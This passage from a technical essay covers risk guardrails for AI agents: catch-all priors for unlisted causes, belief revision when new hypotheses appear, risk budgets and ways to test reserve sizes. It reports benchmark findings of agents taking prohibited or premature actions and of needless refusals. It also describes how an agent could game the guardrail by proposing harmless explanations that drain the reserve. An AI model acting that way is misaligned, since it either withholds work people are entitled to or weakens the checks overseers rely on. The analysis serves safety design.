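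If h can differ between the options, the restart could be safer by as much as 0.0209 or more dangerous by as much as 0.0191. Maximality then rejects neither option, and the plant's operators have to ask someone or use a further rule. Engineers can investigate whether a restart and a delay share the same h by examining the pumps and software. An unlisted fault that is already disturbing the pumps may make waiting as dangerous as restarting, while one that does harm only when the software loads its settings threatens only the restart.

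The best remedy for both problems is to let r × h vary with the action. Among actions that respond to the same fault, familiar or reversible ones should get a lower h. Across tasks, r should vary too, because the list of causes for a familiar system probably leaves out fewer of them.

Leaving this adjustment to the agent would be unwise. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one respect, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, that made acting right in one and wrong in the other. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

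The models were no more cautious about taking actions than about providing information. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the model had seen it.

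Newer models may do better, but models that improved at completing tasks didn't reliably improve at restraint. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more accurately than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back. The benchmark is easier than the plant's problem in one respect, because each task contained a sign that something was wrong, while an unlisted cause may give no sign.

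### When refusing does harm

A guardrail can make people less safe by blocking an action that is dangerous but less dangerous than doing nothing. Suppose restarting a water plant's software has a 0.006 chance of spoiling the water and leaving it alone has a 0.009 chance. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 0.005 will block the restart and leave the plant with the higher risk. The expected cost of refusing should include the harm that doing nothing could lead to. At $10 million per incident, a refusal that takes $50,000 in staff time has an expected cost of $140,000, against $60,000 for the restart.

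Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2026 paper. Their comparison assumes that withholding a prediction is the conservative choice. They say that the threshold needs separate analysis if abstaining carries risk, and that an agent needs a conservative default action. The default needs the same scrutiny as any other action, and its own h. If the plant's default is manual control, staff should practise it and record the results. They would need about 3,000 handovers without harm before the 95% upper limit on the risk per handover fell to 0.001.

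Experiments on AI agents also show how much authorized work excessive caution can prevent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested seven models on simulated tasks in personnel management and computer infrastructure. They compared models with no special policy, models with a written instruction to pause when something was missing, and models with software checks before each tool call. The checks looked for missing information, confirmed the state of the system and used a separate model to judge whether the user had authorized the action. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of authorized actions carried out.

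| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Software checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o blocked many more hazardous actions but completed only one of the 24 authorized scenarios (4%). It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The specific checks did better on both measures for all three models, but with so few authorized scenarios, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The checks cover only gaps that a designer has already thought of, so they can supplement a reserve but not replace it.

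A strict threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a model that is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones can make fewer of both. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary measurements of both errors for 13 models in simulated tasks that lasted 14.7 turns on average.

| Model | Rate of completing prohibited actions | Rate of refusing permitted ones |
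| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Models that completed more prohibited actions generally refused more permitted ones too. Claude Opus 4.6 is a partial exception because it took few unsafe actions but refused needlessly more often than similarly safe models. An operator who finds a guardrail both too strict and too lenient may therefore gain more from improving its harm estimator than from changing its threshold.

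### Many actions, one hidden cause

A guardrail that judges actions one at a time can also miss a danger the actions share. Suppose 100 plants run the same slow software and an agent proposes restarting it at all of them overnight. Each restart has a reserve of 0.02 and an h of 0.10, so the catch-all adds 0.002 to each estimate. The total effect depends on whether the slowness has the same cause at every plant or separate causes.

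| Harm from unlisted causes (invented) | Separate causes | One shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of plants harmed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is harmed | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that five or more are harmed | 2 in a million | 2% |

If the plants share a cause, the chance that any are harmed is lower, but the chance that five or more are harmed is nearly 10,000 times as high. The individual estimates are the same whether or not the plants share a cause, so a guardrail that evaluates only one restart at a time can't distinguish the two cases.

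If the shared cause is unlisted, restarting all the plants at once would harm ten of them on average. Staggering the restarts would limit the harm to at most one plant, provided the operator tests the water after each restart and stops at the first problem. Ten clean results in a row would also reduce the probability of a shared unlisted cause from 0.02 to about 0.007. Staggering works only if the harm shows up before the next restart.

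Small increases can also add up over a sequence of actions. With α = 0.2, the log-odds guardrail would allow ten actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.19. If the increases add together, the odds of harm become nearly seven times as high, and a probability of 0.002 becomes 0.013. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and say that the total risk needs a limit separate from the one on each action. They suggest dividing that limit among the actions, either by giving each a fixed allowance or by keeping a running *risk budget*.

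For ordinary probabilities, a risk budget is easy to justify because the chance that at least one action does harm is never greater than the sum of the individual chances, however the risks are related. A budget of 0.05 would cover 16 restarts, each with a 0.0030 chance of harm. A budget also stops an agent from getting a dangerous change approved by splitting it into many small steps, provided the estimates for the steps add up to at least the risk of the whole change.

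But the budget limits only the chance of harm, not the number of plants harmed, so the operator also needs to limit how many plants are exposed at once. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether to reset the budget after each episode. A reset makes sense for a risk that ends with the episode, such as a storm, but not for one that persists, such as an undiscovered fault in the control software.

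## Revising probabilities when a new explanation is found

An engineer may think of a previously unlisted fault, or another plant may suffer from it first and report it. The fault then becomes an explicit hypothesis. The harm estimator needs a probability for it, and new probabilities for the old hypotheses and for whatever is still missing.

### Why Bayes' rule can't add a hypothesis

Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses that are already in the model. It discards the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. It cannot add a newly discovered explanation, because a hypothesis that was never in the model has no prior to multiply by a likelihood. Pettigrew notes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers have a range of arguments for how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory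 account of how to respond to a new possibility.

The philosopher Clark Glymour identified a related difficulty in 1980, the *problem of old evidence*. Once people have observed something, they are certain of it, so P(E) is 1. The likelihood P(E | H) is also 1, because E is certain whatever else is true. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior equal to the prior, so E does not support the new theory. *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Strevens 2012) explains the usual example, a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the shift since the nineteenth century, before Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. Physicists count it among the strongest evidence for general relativity, but by this calculation it does not support the theory.

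Colin Howson and Peter Urbach proposed updating on the old evidence as if nobody had seen it yet. Strevens objects that it is hard to know how probable you would have found something you have known all your life. Another proposal is to update on the discovery that the theory implies the evidence. But someone may have built the theory to imply that evidence, in which case they knew of the implication from the start and have no later discovery to update on.

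A harm estimator can redo its past updates with a new hypothesis included more easily than a physicist can. If it has stored its priors separately from its evidence, it can add the hypothesis to the priors and run the whole calculation again.

### Shaving off the catch-all

The new hypothesis still needs a prior. In John Earman's picture, this probability is taken from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep their priors. If the catch-all had probability r and the new hypothesis is given p, the catch-all is left with r − p.

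Earman was not satisfied with shaving off, for two reasons. First, later theories get smaller and smaller priors. If each new theory took half of the remaining reserve, the tenth would start with about a thousandth of the original. Second, shaving off doesn't describe scientific revolutions well, because it leaves the probabilities of the old theories unchanged, while a radically new theory can change how people understand them.

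Strevens adds that people who overestimate their grasp of the possibilities may run out of reserve. He considers "taxing" the existing theories whenever a new one needs a prior. But with no reserve, the probabilities of the listed theories always add up to one, which commits a scientist to betting at terrible odds that no plausible new theory will turn up.

### The food inspector's third hypothesis

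Wenmackers and Romeijn's *open-minded Bayesianism* combines shaving off with replayed history. In their example, a food inspector starts with two hypotheses about a kitchen, gets positive results from all five dishes tested, and only then considers that the test strips might be contaminated.

In the *vocal* version of the method, the inspector writes the catch-all into every formula but gives it no numbers. Let r be its prior and x the probability of five positives if it is true. Each kitchen hypothesis starts with (1 − r)/2, and the probability of the evidence is

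P(E) = (1 − r)/2 × (10⁻¹⁰ + 3.2 × 10⁻⁴) + r × x

Neither kitchen hypothesis has a definite posterior, because r and x are unknown. But the ratio of their posteriors is still definite, because the unknown terms cancel, as they do in Salmon's formula. The inspector also knows that the result was very improbable under both hypotheses, which is a reason to look for another hypothesis.

When she realizes that the strips may be contaminated, she splits r into a prior for that explanation and a smaller reserve, as if she had made the split before the first dish arrived. The table shows the result if all the explicit hypotheses have equal priors and one of them is true.

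| Hypothesis | Likelihood of five positives | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen takes precautions | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000003 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Kitchen doesn't take precautions | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Test strips are contaminated | 1 | Not listed | 0.9997 |

Contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, previously the most probable explanation. The old evidence has therefore confirmed the new hypothesis. The ratio depends on giving the two hypotheses equal priors, which favours contaminated strips.

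The *silent* version leaves the catch-all out of the formulas and makes every probability conditional on the current list. When the inspector adds a hypothesis, she gives it a posterior p directly and multiplies the other hypotheses' probabilities by (1 − p). This is simpler, but the method doesn't require p to reflect the evidence from the five dishes, so she could choose 0.1 or 0.9. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which the inspector uses the silent method until she has a new hypothesis, switches to the vocal method to calculate its posterior, and then returns to the silent method.

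The replay also depends on what she wrote down. While she trusted the strips, she could have recorded "five infected dishes" instead of "five positive strips", since the two meant the same to her. But contaminated strips would explain positive results, not infected dishes, so a record of "five infected dishes" would have left out the evidence for her third hypothesis.

### What an indefinite reserve costs

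The probabilities the inspector gets from this method are conditional on the truth being on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, and like Shimony they think it isn't sensible to give the catch-all a definite prior. Leaving it without one also avoids Earman's first worry, because a reserve with no value can't be used up. They acknowledge that the worry returns once somebody gives the reserve a number, as the operator of a guardrail has to.

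The catch-all's likelihood also needs a value. Strevens considers using the weighted average of the listed hypotheses' likelihoods. This is convenient because the evidence would never change the reserve, but he asks why anyone would bother to formulate new theories if they were going to predict much the same things as the old ones. The inspector's case supports his objection, since five positives would have left her reserve unchanged even though it contained a hypothesis that made them certain.

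Wenmackers and Romeijn only partly answer the worry about revolutions. The method covers new theories about a fixed set of possible observations, and they say that changing that set would be more radical. This would happen at a plant if a new fault showed up only in something the sensors had never recorded, so there would be no old evidence to replay.

### Keeping the old ratios

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a more general rule in 2013, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When people become aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same:

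P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. The name reflects the direction of the change, since a discovery expands the set of possibilities, whereas ordinary evidence shrinks it.

Shaving off satisfies this rule because it leaves the old probabilities unchanged. Reducing the probability of every old hypothesis by the same proportion also satisfies it. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility gets. In Karni and Vierø's model, the probability of further surprises can fall after a discovery, because there may be one fewer left to find, or rise, because the discovery may be a sign that there are more.

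Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the rule may hold for rival theories that exclude one another, but they reject it as a general requirement. In one of their counterexamples, your partner says she is working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This should lower the ratio of the probability of an affair to that of an ordinary warm friendship.

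Their other examples include a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. You wonder whether tonight's film will be a thriller or a comedy, then realize that its language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy. The ratio changes even though the new distinction only divides the old possibilities more finely.

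Defenders of the rule could reply that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no ratio between the same two propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it would mean that the rule rarely applies to real cases. In the cinema example, defenders could say that you are only correcting sloppy reasoning, since you already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you couldn't have drawn the conclusion before it occurred to you that a film could be difficult because of its language.

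The most promising reply divides the change into two steps: you first add the party as a possibility while keeping the old ratios, then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, because you have received no new evidence. But in the party example, reconsidering the old evidence would prompt it. Your partner's visit was surprising if the two were merely warm friends, and it is less surprising now that you realize warm friends might be planning a party. This raises the likelihood of the visit under "warm friends", which changes the ratio.

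A harm estimator can keep the old ratios if the new cause is a separate rival and leaves every old likelihood unchanged. The ratios may no longer hold if the discovery is a new way for an old hypothesis to be true. For example, if the plant's engineers learned that a bad update can also cause a memory leak, they would have to reconsider what both hypotheses predict.

### The other tenant and the other tails

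Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases that are harder to repair. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, you think a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

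The table shows reasonable answers, using illustrative figures for the new possibilities.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | Not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | Not considered | 0.1 |

In the flat example, the ratio of the landlord's probability to Bob's stays the same, and the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the coin example, the ratio of heads to tails stays the same, and the lion becomes less probable. Reverse Bayesianism rules out both results if it applies to every pair of old propositions. "Bob" and "a tenant" both started at 0.5, so they would have to stay equal, which leaves no probability for another tenant.

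Steele and Stefánsson had proposed applying the rule only to pairs of possibilities that the new one isn't relevant to. This restricted rule gives the right answer in the flat example. But in the coin example, Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the rule keeps those two equally probable. Any probability given to Stonehenge then makes a fair coin more likely to land tails than heads. Mahtani points out that the two examples have the same formal structure, and concludes that no formal restriction could handle both. She argues that the examples differ in the attitudes you already had towards possibilities you weren't consciously considering. For instance, you would have been surprised to learn that the new engraving affected the toss, even if you had never thought about engravings.

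Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates revising what someone is aware of from extending their beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism.

For the water plant, the right revision depends on where the old probability came from. Suppose the network fault is the only hardware cause on the list, with a probability of 0.09, and an engineer then thinks of a failing disk. If the 0.09 came from tests of the network, the case resembles the flat. The disk's probability should come from the reserve, which makes hardware as a whole more probable. If the 0.09 came from a record showing that 9% of slowdowns are hardware faults, the case resembles the coin, and the disk's probability should come out of the network fault's 0.09. An estimator that stores only the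 number lacks the information to choose between these revisions.

### Whether people keep the ratios

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on 344 participants in Germany. Each group watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, without being told the proportions. Participants estimated the probability of each prize, with payments that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a hidden urn of 15 balls, either all worth 15 tokens or all worth 375, showed everyone one ball and tipped the contents into the first urn. Participants then repeated their estimates.

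Participants in two of the experiment's four treatments were told at the start that the urn held exactly two prizes. Those in the other two were warned that new balls might be added at any point. The average ratio between the old prizes, whose true value was 0.67, changed by no more than 0.04 in any treatment. The change was statistically significant in only one treatment, where it was tiny. A Bayesian test favoured an unchanged ratio in all four, by factors of about 7 to 16.

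Participants' estimates for the old prizes fell by 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, so they weren't simply repeating their first answers. Individual ratios were less stable than the averages, and only 68 of the 343 participants in the analysis kept theirs exactly constant. The experiment also made the rule easy to follow. Everyone could see that the old balls were still in the urn, so the correct ratio could not have changed, and none of the complications in Mahtani's cases arose.

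The results for the reserve are less encouraging. Participants could leave some probability unassigned, which implied a belief in prizes they hadn't seen. Of the 193 who had been warned about new balls, 182 assigned all of it, and only 6 left some for an unseen prize. After the surprise, that number rose to 27.

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in a presentation also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe a second experiment that measured the reserve directly. In it, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which held two to four colours. After each draw they estimated the share of every colour seen so far and of "any other" colour. They again kept the ratios roughly constant when a new colour appeared. The reserve they reported tended to fall as they drew more marbles, although about a third still expected another colour after 30 draws.

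When a new colour appeared, the total probability that participants gave to it and to any further colours was usually larger than what they had given to "any other" before. This is the unpacking effect that Tversky and Koehler described. Participants took part of the new colour's probability from the old colours, so shaving off alone doesn't match what people do.

People may abandon the old ratios when they suspect that the world has changed. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, reports that participants eventually replaced their whole model when a change of regime was possible. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), extended the original theoretical model so that a discovery can rule out old possibilities as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) describes someone who holds several priors,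 updates each by reverse Bayesianism, and then uses whichever has become the most credible. Even slight doubt about the original prior can make this person appear to violate reverse Bayesianism. Plant operators who discover that their sensors have been misreporting for months have a similar reason to doubt their prior, since the old ratios came from those sensors.

### Keeping a place for unknown theories

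Some philosophers think these extra rules are unnecessary. In *Probabilities for new theories*, Maher (1995) argues that ordinary Bayesian theory already handles theories nobody has considered before and allows a new theory to change the probabilities of the old ones. As Steele and Stefánsson describe his approach, the reasoner's model includes a variable for each theory that nobody has formulated yet, and the reasoner gives each of these theories a probability above zero.

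The plant's estimator could include the statement "the next cause that an engineer proposes is the true one" and give it a probability of 0.008. When an engineer proposes a cause, that identifies what the statement refers to, and the estimator updates by Bayes' rule as usual. The ratios between the probabilities of the existing causes can change, because the proposal is evidence. If engineers tend to propose clock faults after seeing delayed messages, and network faults delay messages, then the proposal of a clock fault slightly favours a network fault over a memory leak.

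de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, also defends the orthodox theory. On this view, becoming aware of something means becoming able to tell apart possibilities that the model already contained, and catch-all propositions are not defective, as many critics suppose.

The approach is coherent and explains why the ratios sometimes change, but an operator can't know in advance how probable each possible proposal is under each cause, as the approach requires, because some proposals are ones that nobody can yet describe. In practice, an engineer would have to make those judgments after hearing the proposal, which is close to what Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend.

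### A fourth cause at the water plant

Suppose an engineer at the invented water plant realizes that the server's clock may have drifted, causing the software to treat sensor messages as late and keep waiting for them. If so, a restart could dose the water at the wrong times, and the probability of harm from restarting is 0.30. The engineer moves 0.008 of the 0.02 reserve to this hypothesis.

The operator can then leave the reserve at 0.012 or refill it to 0.02 by scaling down the probabilities of all four explicit hypotheses by a little under 1%. Both options keep the ratios between those probabilities the same. In the table, the probability of harm from a cause that is still unlisted, h, is set to 0.10.

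| Reserve (invented figures) | Three old causes | Clock fault | Catch-all | Estimated harm | Guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the discovery | 0.980 | Not listed | 0.020 | 0.0030 | Allows |
| Left to drain | 0.980 | 0.0080 | 0.012 | 0.0046 | Allows |
| Refilled | 0.972 | 0.0079 | 0.020 | 0.0054 | Blocks |

The threshold is 0.005, so the verdict depends on whether the catch-all is refilled. Refilling is usually better, because the 0.02 was an estimate of how often lists like this one are incomplete, and finding one omission is no evidence that it was the last. If the clock fault turns out to be the true cause and a new kind of incident, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 8/400 to 9/401, or 0.022. If the catch-all instead lost 40% of its probability at every discovery, as it did here, it would fall to 0.0043 after three, which is below the threshold. The catch-all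 alone could then never block an action, however dangerous the unlisted causes were.

Draining the reserve would also give an AI agent a way to get its actions approved. Suppose the agent proposes a harmless explanation and the engineer moves 0.008 to it. Unless the operator refills the reserve, the estimated harm falls from 0.0030 to 0.0022 without anyone having checked anything. Refilling it keeps the estimate at about 0.0030.

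The refilled reserve should still respond to evidence. If it rose after every discovery and never fell after a failed search, the operator could predict that the probability of the three original causes would fall, and should already have lowered it. Suppose the engineers think they have a 10% chance of finding a cause like the clock fault in an afternoon's search, and finding one would raise the total probability outside the original three causes from 0.02 to about 0.028. A failed search must then lower that total to about 0.019, so that the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current 0.02.

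### Replaying the evidence and the approvals

The prior of 0.008 for the clock fault has to leave out the evidence that suggested the fault, or the estimator will count that evidence twice. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates for priors set after the event, and the plant could take these rates from other plants' records. An engineer who hasn't seen today's readings could also set the prior.

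The next step is to rescore the stored evidence. Suppose the sensor had already given the strange pressure reading, which has a likelihood of 0.1 under the clock fault and an average likelihood of 0.00118 under the three old causes. The odds of the clock fault against the old causes rise from about 1 to 120 to about 2 to 3, which gives it 41% of the probability on the listed causes. The average harm over the four listed causes is then about 0.13. Even if the reading was certain under the catch-all and unlisted causes were harmless, the overall estimate would be at least 0.011, and the guardrail would block the restart. An estimator that gave the clock fault a probability of 0.008 today without rescoring the reading would miss nearly all of this increase in estimated harm.

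The likelihood of 0.1 has to account for the hypothesis's flexibility. Strevens notes that when scientists adjust a flexible theory to fit an observation, the adjusted settings gain support but the theory as a whole doesn't. If a drifting clock could produce many readings, depending on the size of the drift, the engineer should average the likelihood over all plausible drifts rather than use only the drift that fits the observed reading.

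The engineers can replay the evidence only if the plant has kept the raw readings with their times. Like the inspector's "infected dish", a log entry such as "consistent with memory leak" records a conclusion that the new hypothesis makes doubtful. The plant also needs to keep each hypothesis's prior and the reason for it, so that the engineers can tell whether a case is like the flat or the coin.

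The operator should then recheck earlier approvals, starting with standing permissions and actions whose effects can still be reversed. If the guardrail has allowed routine restarts under the old list, the estimated risk of each future restart rises from 0.0030 to 0.0054, so a risk budget of 0.05 covers 9 of them instead of 16. For past restarts, staff can compare the dosing times with an independent clock and test any water still in the tanks. The operator should also recheck past refusals, since a new explanation can show that a blocked action was safe.

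## Testing whether the reserve is the right size

The clock fault shows that the water plant's list was incomplete once. One case is far too little evidence to judge whether a reserve of 0.02 is the right size, so the operator needs a way to test it.

### Hiding a known cause

The quickest test is to remove a known cause from the estimator's list. Suppose the engineers remove corrupted settings from the original list of three causes, then run the estimator on logs from past incidents that corrupted settings caused. The catch-all should gain probability if it works properly. In the table, the catch-all starts with a probability of 0.02 and gives the logs a likelihood of 0.05, and the probability of harm from an unlisted cause, h, is 0.10.

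| Logs (invented) | Average likelihood under the two remaining causes | Updated probability of the catch-all | Estimated harm | Guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlike either remaining cause | 0.002 | 0.34 | 0.034 | Blocks |
| Much like a memory leak | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0016 | Allows |

The restart in the second incident goes ahead because the logs fit a memory leak well. A reserve of about 0.09 would have blocked it, but comparing the settings with a backup would be an easier remedy. The engineers should also test the estimator on incidents that the two remaining causes do explain, because an estimator that always gives a high probability to an unlisted cause would pass the first half of the test.

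The main weakness of this test is that somebody had already thought of the hidden cause. The engineer who chose the likelihood of 0.05 may have had faults like corrupted settings in mind, and a language model trained on text about such faults retains that information after they are removed from the list. Passing therefore shows only that the estimator can detect familiar kinds of omission. Checks of fit between model and data can also suggest that a cause is missing, by finding observations that are very improbable under every listed cause, but they don't determine how large the reserve should be.

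### Language models and "none of the above"

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran much the same test on language models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. They replaced the right answer with "None of the above" in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. Scores fell by 30–50% across 28 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, dropped from 90.1% to 60.3%. The fall was smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and then compare it with the options.

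Training Llama 3 8B on such questions roughly doubled its score when "none" was right, from 28.5% to 57.7%, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was one of the wrong options. The training had partly just made the model choose "none" more often.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight much newer models on 194 questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer and one without, and models could abstain on both. Removing the right answer made the models abstain only 5 percentage points more often on average. ChatGPT Astra had the largest rise, from 63% to 74%. Astra abstained so often even when the right answer was available that, by Bayes' theorem, an abstention would raise a reserve of 0.02 only to about 0.023.

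This may reflect the questions more than how the models use the option. A model that has no information about a finding can't detect that it is missing from the choices, and "I abstain from answering" covers ordinary doubt as well as a missing answer.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) avoided much of that problem by giving models the passages that the questions were about. The models matched five questions to a shared pool of answers and could reply "none". After the researchers deleted two of the five right answers, the eleven models still chose an answer for between 17% and nearly 100% of the questions left without a right answer, depending on the model. When each question appeared alone with "none of these" as a printed option, the range fell to 10–56%, but ten of the eleven models also chose "none of these" more often for questions that did have a right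 answer. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning or set it to the lowest level, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

With the printed option, the models were between 2.3 and 5.1 times as likely to choose "none" when the answer was missing as when it was there. If the same rates held at the plant, a "none" from the model would raise a reserve of 0.02 to between 0.045 and 0.095. That is useful evidence, but far from proof that the cause is unlisted. An operator can measure these rates for the plant's own model by hiding known causes, which gives the catch-all a likelihood for at least one kind of observation.

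Models that output probabilities have a similar problem. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six models for answering questions about videos were almost as confident after the correct answer was removed from the choices, and gave almost no probability to "None of the above". Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested decision models, which spread a total probability of one over a fixed list of choices. When exactly one choice was correct, the confidence of one such model, Jev, differed from its accuracy by an average of about 8 percentage points in one dataset and 3 in another. When no choice was correct, Jev and another model, Liquid d1, still picked one every time, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. A model can therefore be badly overconfident when the correct answer is missing from the list, even if it is well calibrated when the answer is included.

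A newer model may not fix this. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision–language models on 560 concepts from outside the usual fixed sets of classes and found that later releases weren't necessarily better at recognizing them.

### Replaying past cases

Hiding a cause tests how the catch-all responds to evidence, but not whether 0.02 is the right starting point. To test that, the operator can replay past cases in the order they happened. For each case, the estimator gets only the list and logs that existed at the time, and sets its reserve. The engineers then count the cases in which a later investigation established a cause that wasn't on the list. If the average reserve was 0.02, there should be about one such case in 50.

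If the true rate were 0.05, then with h at 0.10 the estimated harm of the original restart would rise from 0.0030 to 0.0060, past the threshold of 0.005. But it takes many cases to distinguish a rate of 0.05 from one of 0.02. Suppose the operator rejects the reserve as too small only if there are so many unlisted causes that a true rate of 0.02 would produce at least that many no more than 5% of the time.

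| Cases replayed | Unlisted causes needed to reject 0.02 | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4 | 24% |
| 100 | 6 | 38% |
| 200 | 8 | 79% |
| 400 | 14 | 94% |

The plant's engineers reopened 50 old diagnoses. With that many, the operator would fail to detect a true rate of 0.05 about three times out of four. The plant has only 25 reports of slow software, so it would have to pool its records with other plants' or test the reserve on all kinds of incident together.

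Hindsight can easily bias a replay. Engineers who reconstruct an old list from memory may include causes they learned about later, so the list should come from documents written at the time. A language model's training data may include accounts of the incident, so only incidents that happened after that data ends are a fair test. If the engineers exclude unsolved incidents, they probably exclude many that had unlisted causes, which makes the reserve look more generous than it is.

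### Scoring the catch-all

A count checks only the average reserve. A *scoring rule*, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, can also reward an estimator for raising its reserve in the right cases. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting platform Metaculus bases its scores on a proper rule called the *log score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and all others score lower.

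To use the logarithmic score at the plant, the operator has to treat the catch-all as one of the outcomes. When the cause is unlisted, the estimator scores −3.9 with a reserve of 0.02 and −3.0 with a reserve of 0.05. When the cause is listed, the larger reserve lowers the score by about 0.03. The larger reserve therefore gives a better average score if more than about one case in 30 has an unlisted cause.

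An estimator with a reserve of zero gets a score of minus infinity the first time an unlisted cause turns up, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it. Metaculus prevents infinite scores on yes-or-no questions by keeping forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. If a plant copied this limit, it would score that estimator as if it had a small reserve.

Suppose that 4 of 200 replayed cases had unlisted causes, and that 3 of those 4 were among ten cases with odd readings. One estimator assigns a reserve of 0.02 to every case. Another assigns 0.30 to the ten odd cases and 0.005 to the rest. Both reserves average about 0.02, which matches the overall frequency of unlisted causes. But if we score only whether the cause was on the list, the first estimator's log scores total −19.6 and the second's total −12.4, so the second is clearly better.

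### When the "other" option changes

Scoring gets harder if the list changes after the forecast. Suppose the estimator gives the catch-all 0.02 on Monday, an engineer thinks of a clock fault on Tuesday, and the clock turns out to be the cause. Monday's forecast should be scored on the 0.02 it gave the catch-all, because the catch-all still included the clock fault then. Forecasting platforms have the same problem whenever a new candidate enters an election.

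The prediction market Manifold handles new answers in its code file *create-answer-cpmm.ts*. In markets where the answers' probabilities must add up to one, users can add an answer only if the market already has an "Other". Anyone holding shares that pay out on "Other" then receives the same number of shares in the new answer, so an old bet still covers everything it covered before. Monday's forecast should be treated the same way.

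Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes a different system, in which a market can open with named candidates, placeholders such as "Person A", and an "Other". When a new candidate appears, Polymarket assigns them a placeholder, and "Other" then covers less. Polymarket advises people not to trade "Other" directly because its definition changes. The price of "Other" is therefore a poor guide to how likely traders think an unnamed candidate is to win.

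Metaculus can add options to a multiple-choice question while it is open. But its *FAQ* says that if something happens that the question's rules didn't provide for, the staff may have to annul the question, and then nobody is scored on it. That is fair to the forecasters, who were answering the question as written. But a plant that annulled cases in the same way would throw out the ones that test whether its reserve is the right size.

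### A guarantee for labels nobody has seen

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. For each candidate label, it measures how unusual the new case would be if it had that label, and compares this with how unusual past cases were with their true labels. It drops the label if the new case would be among the most unusual 10%.

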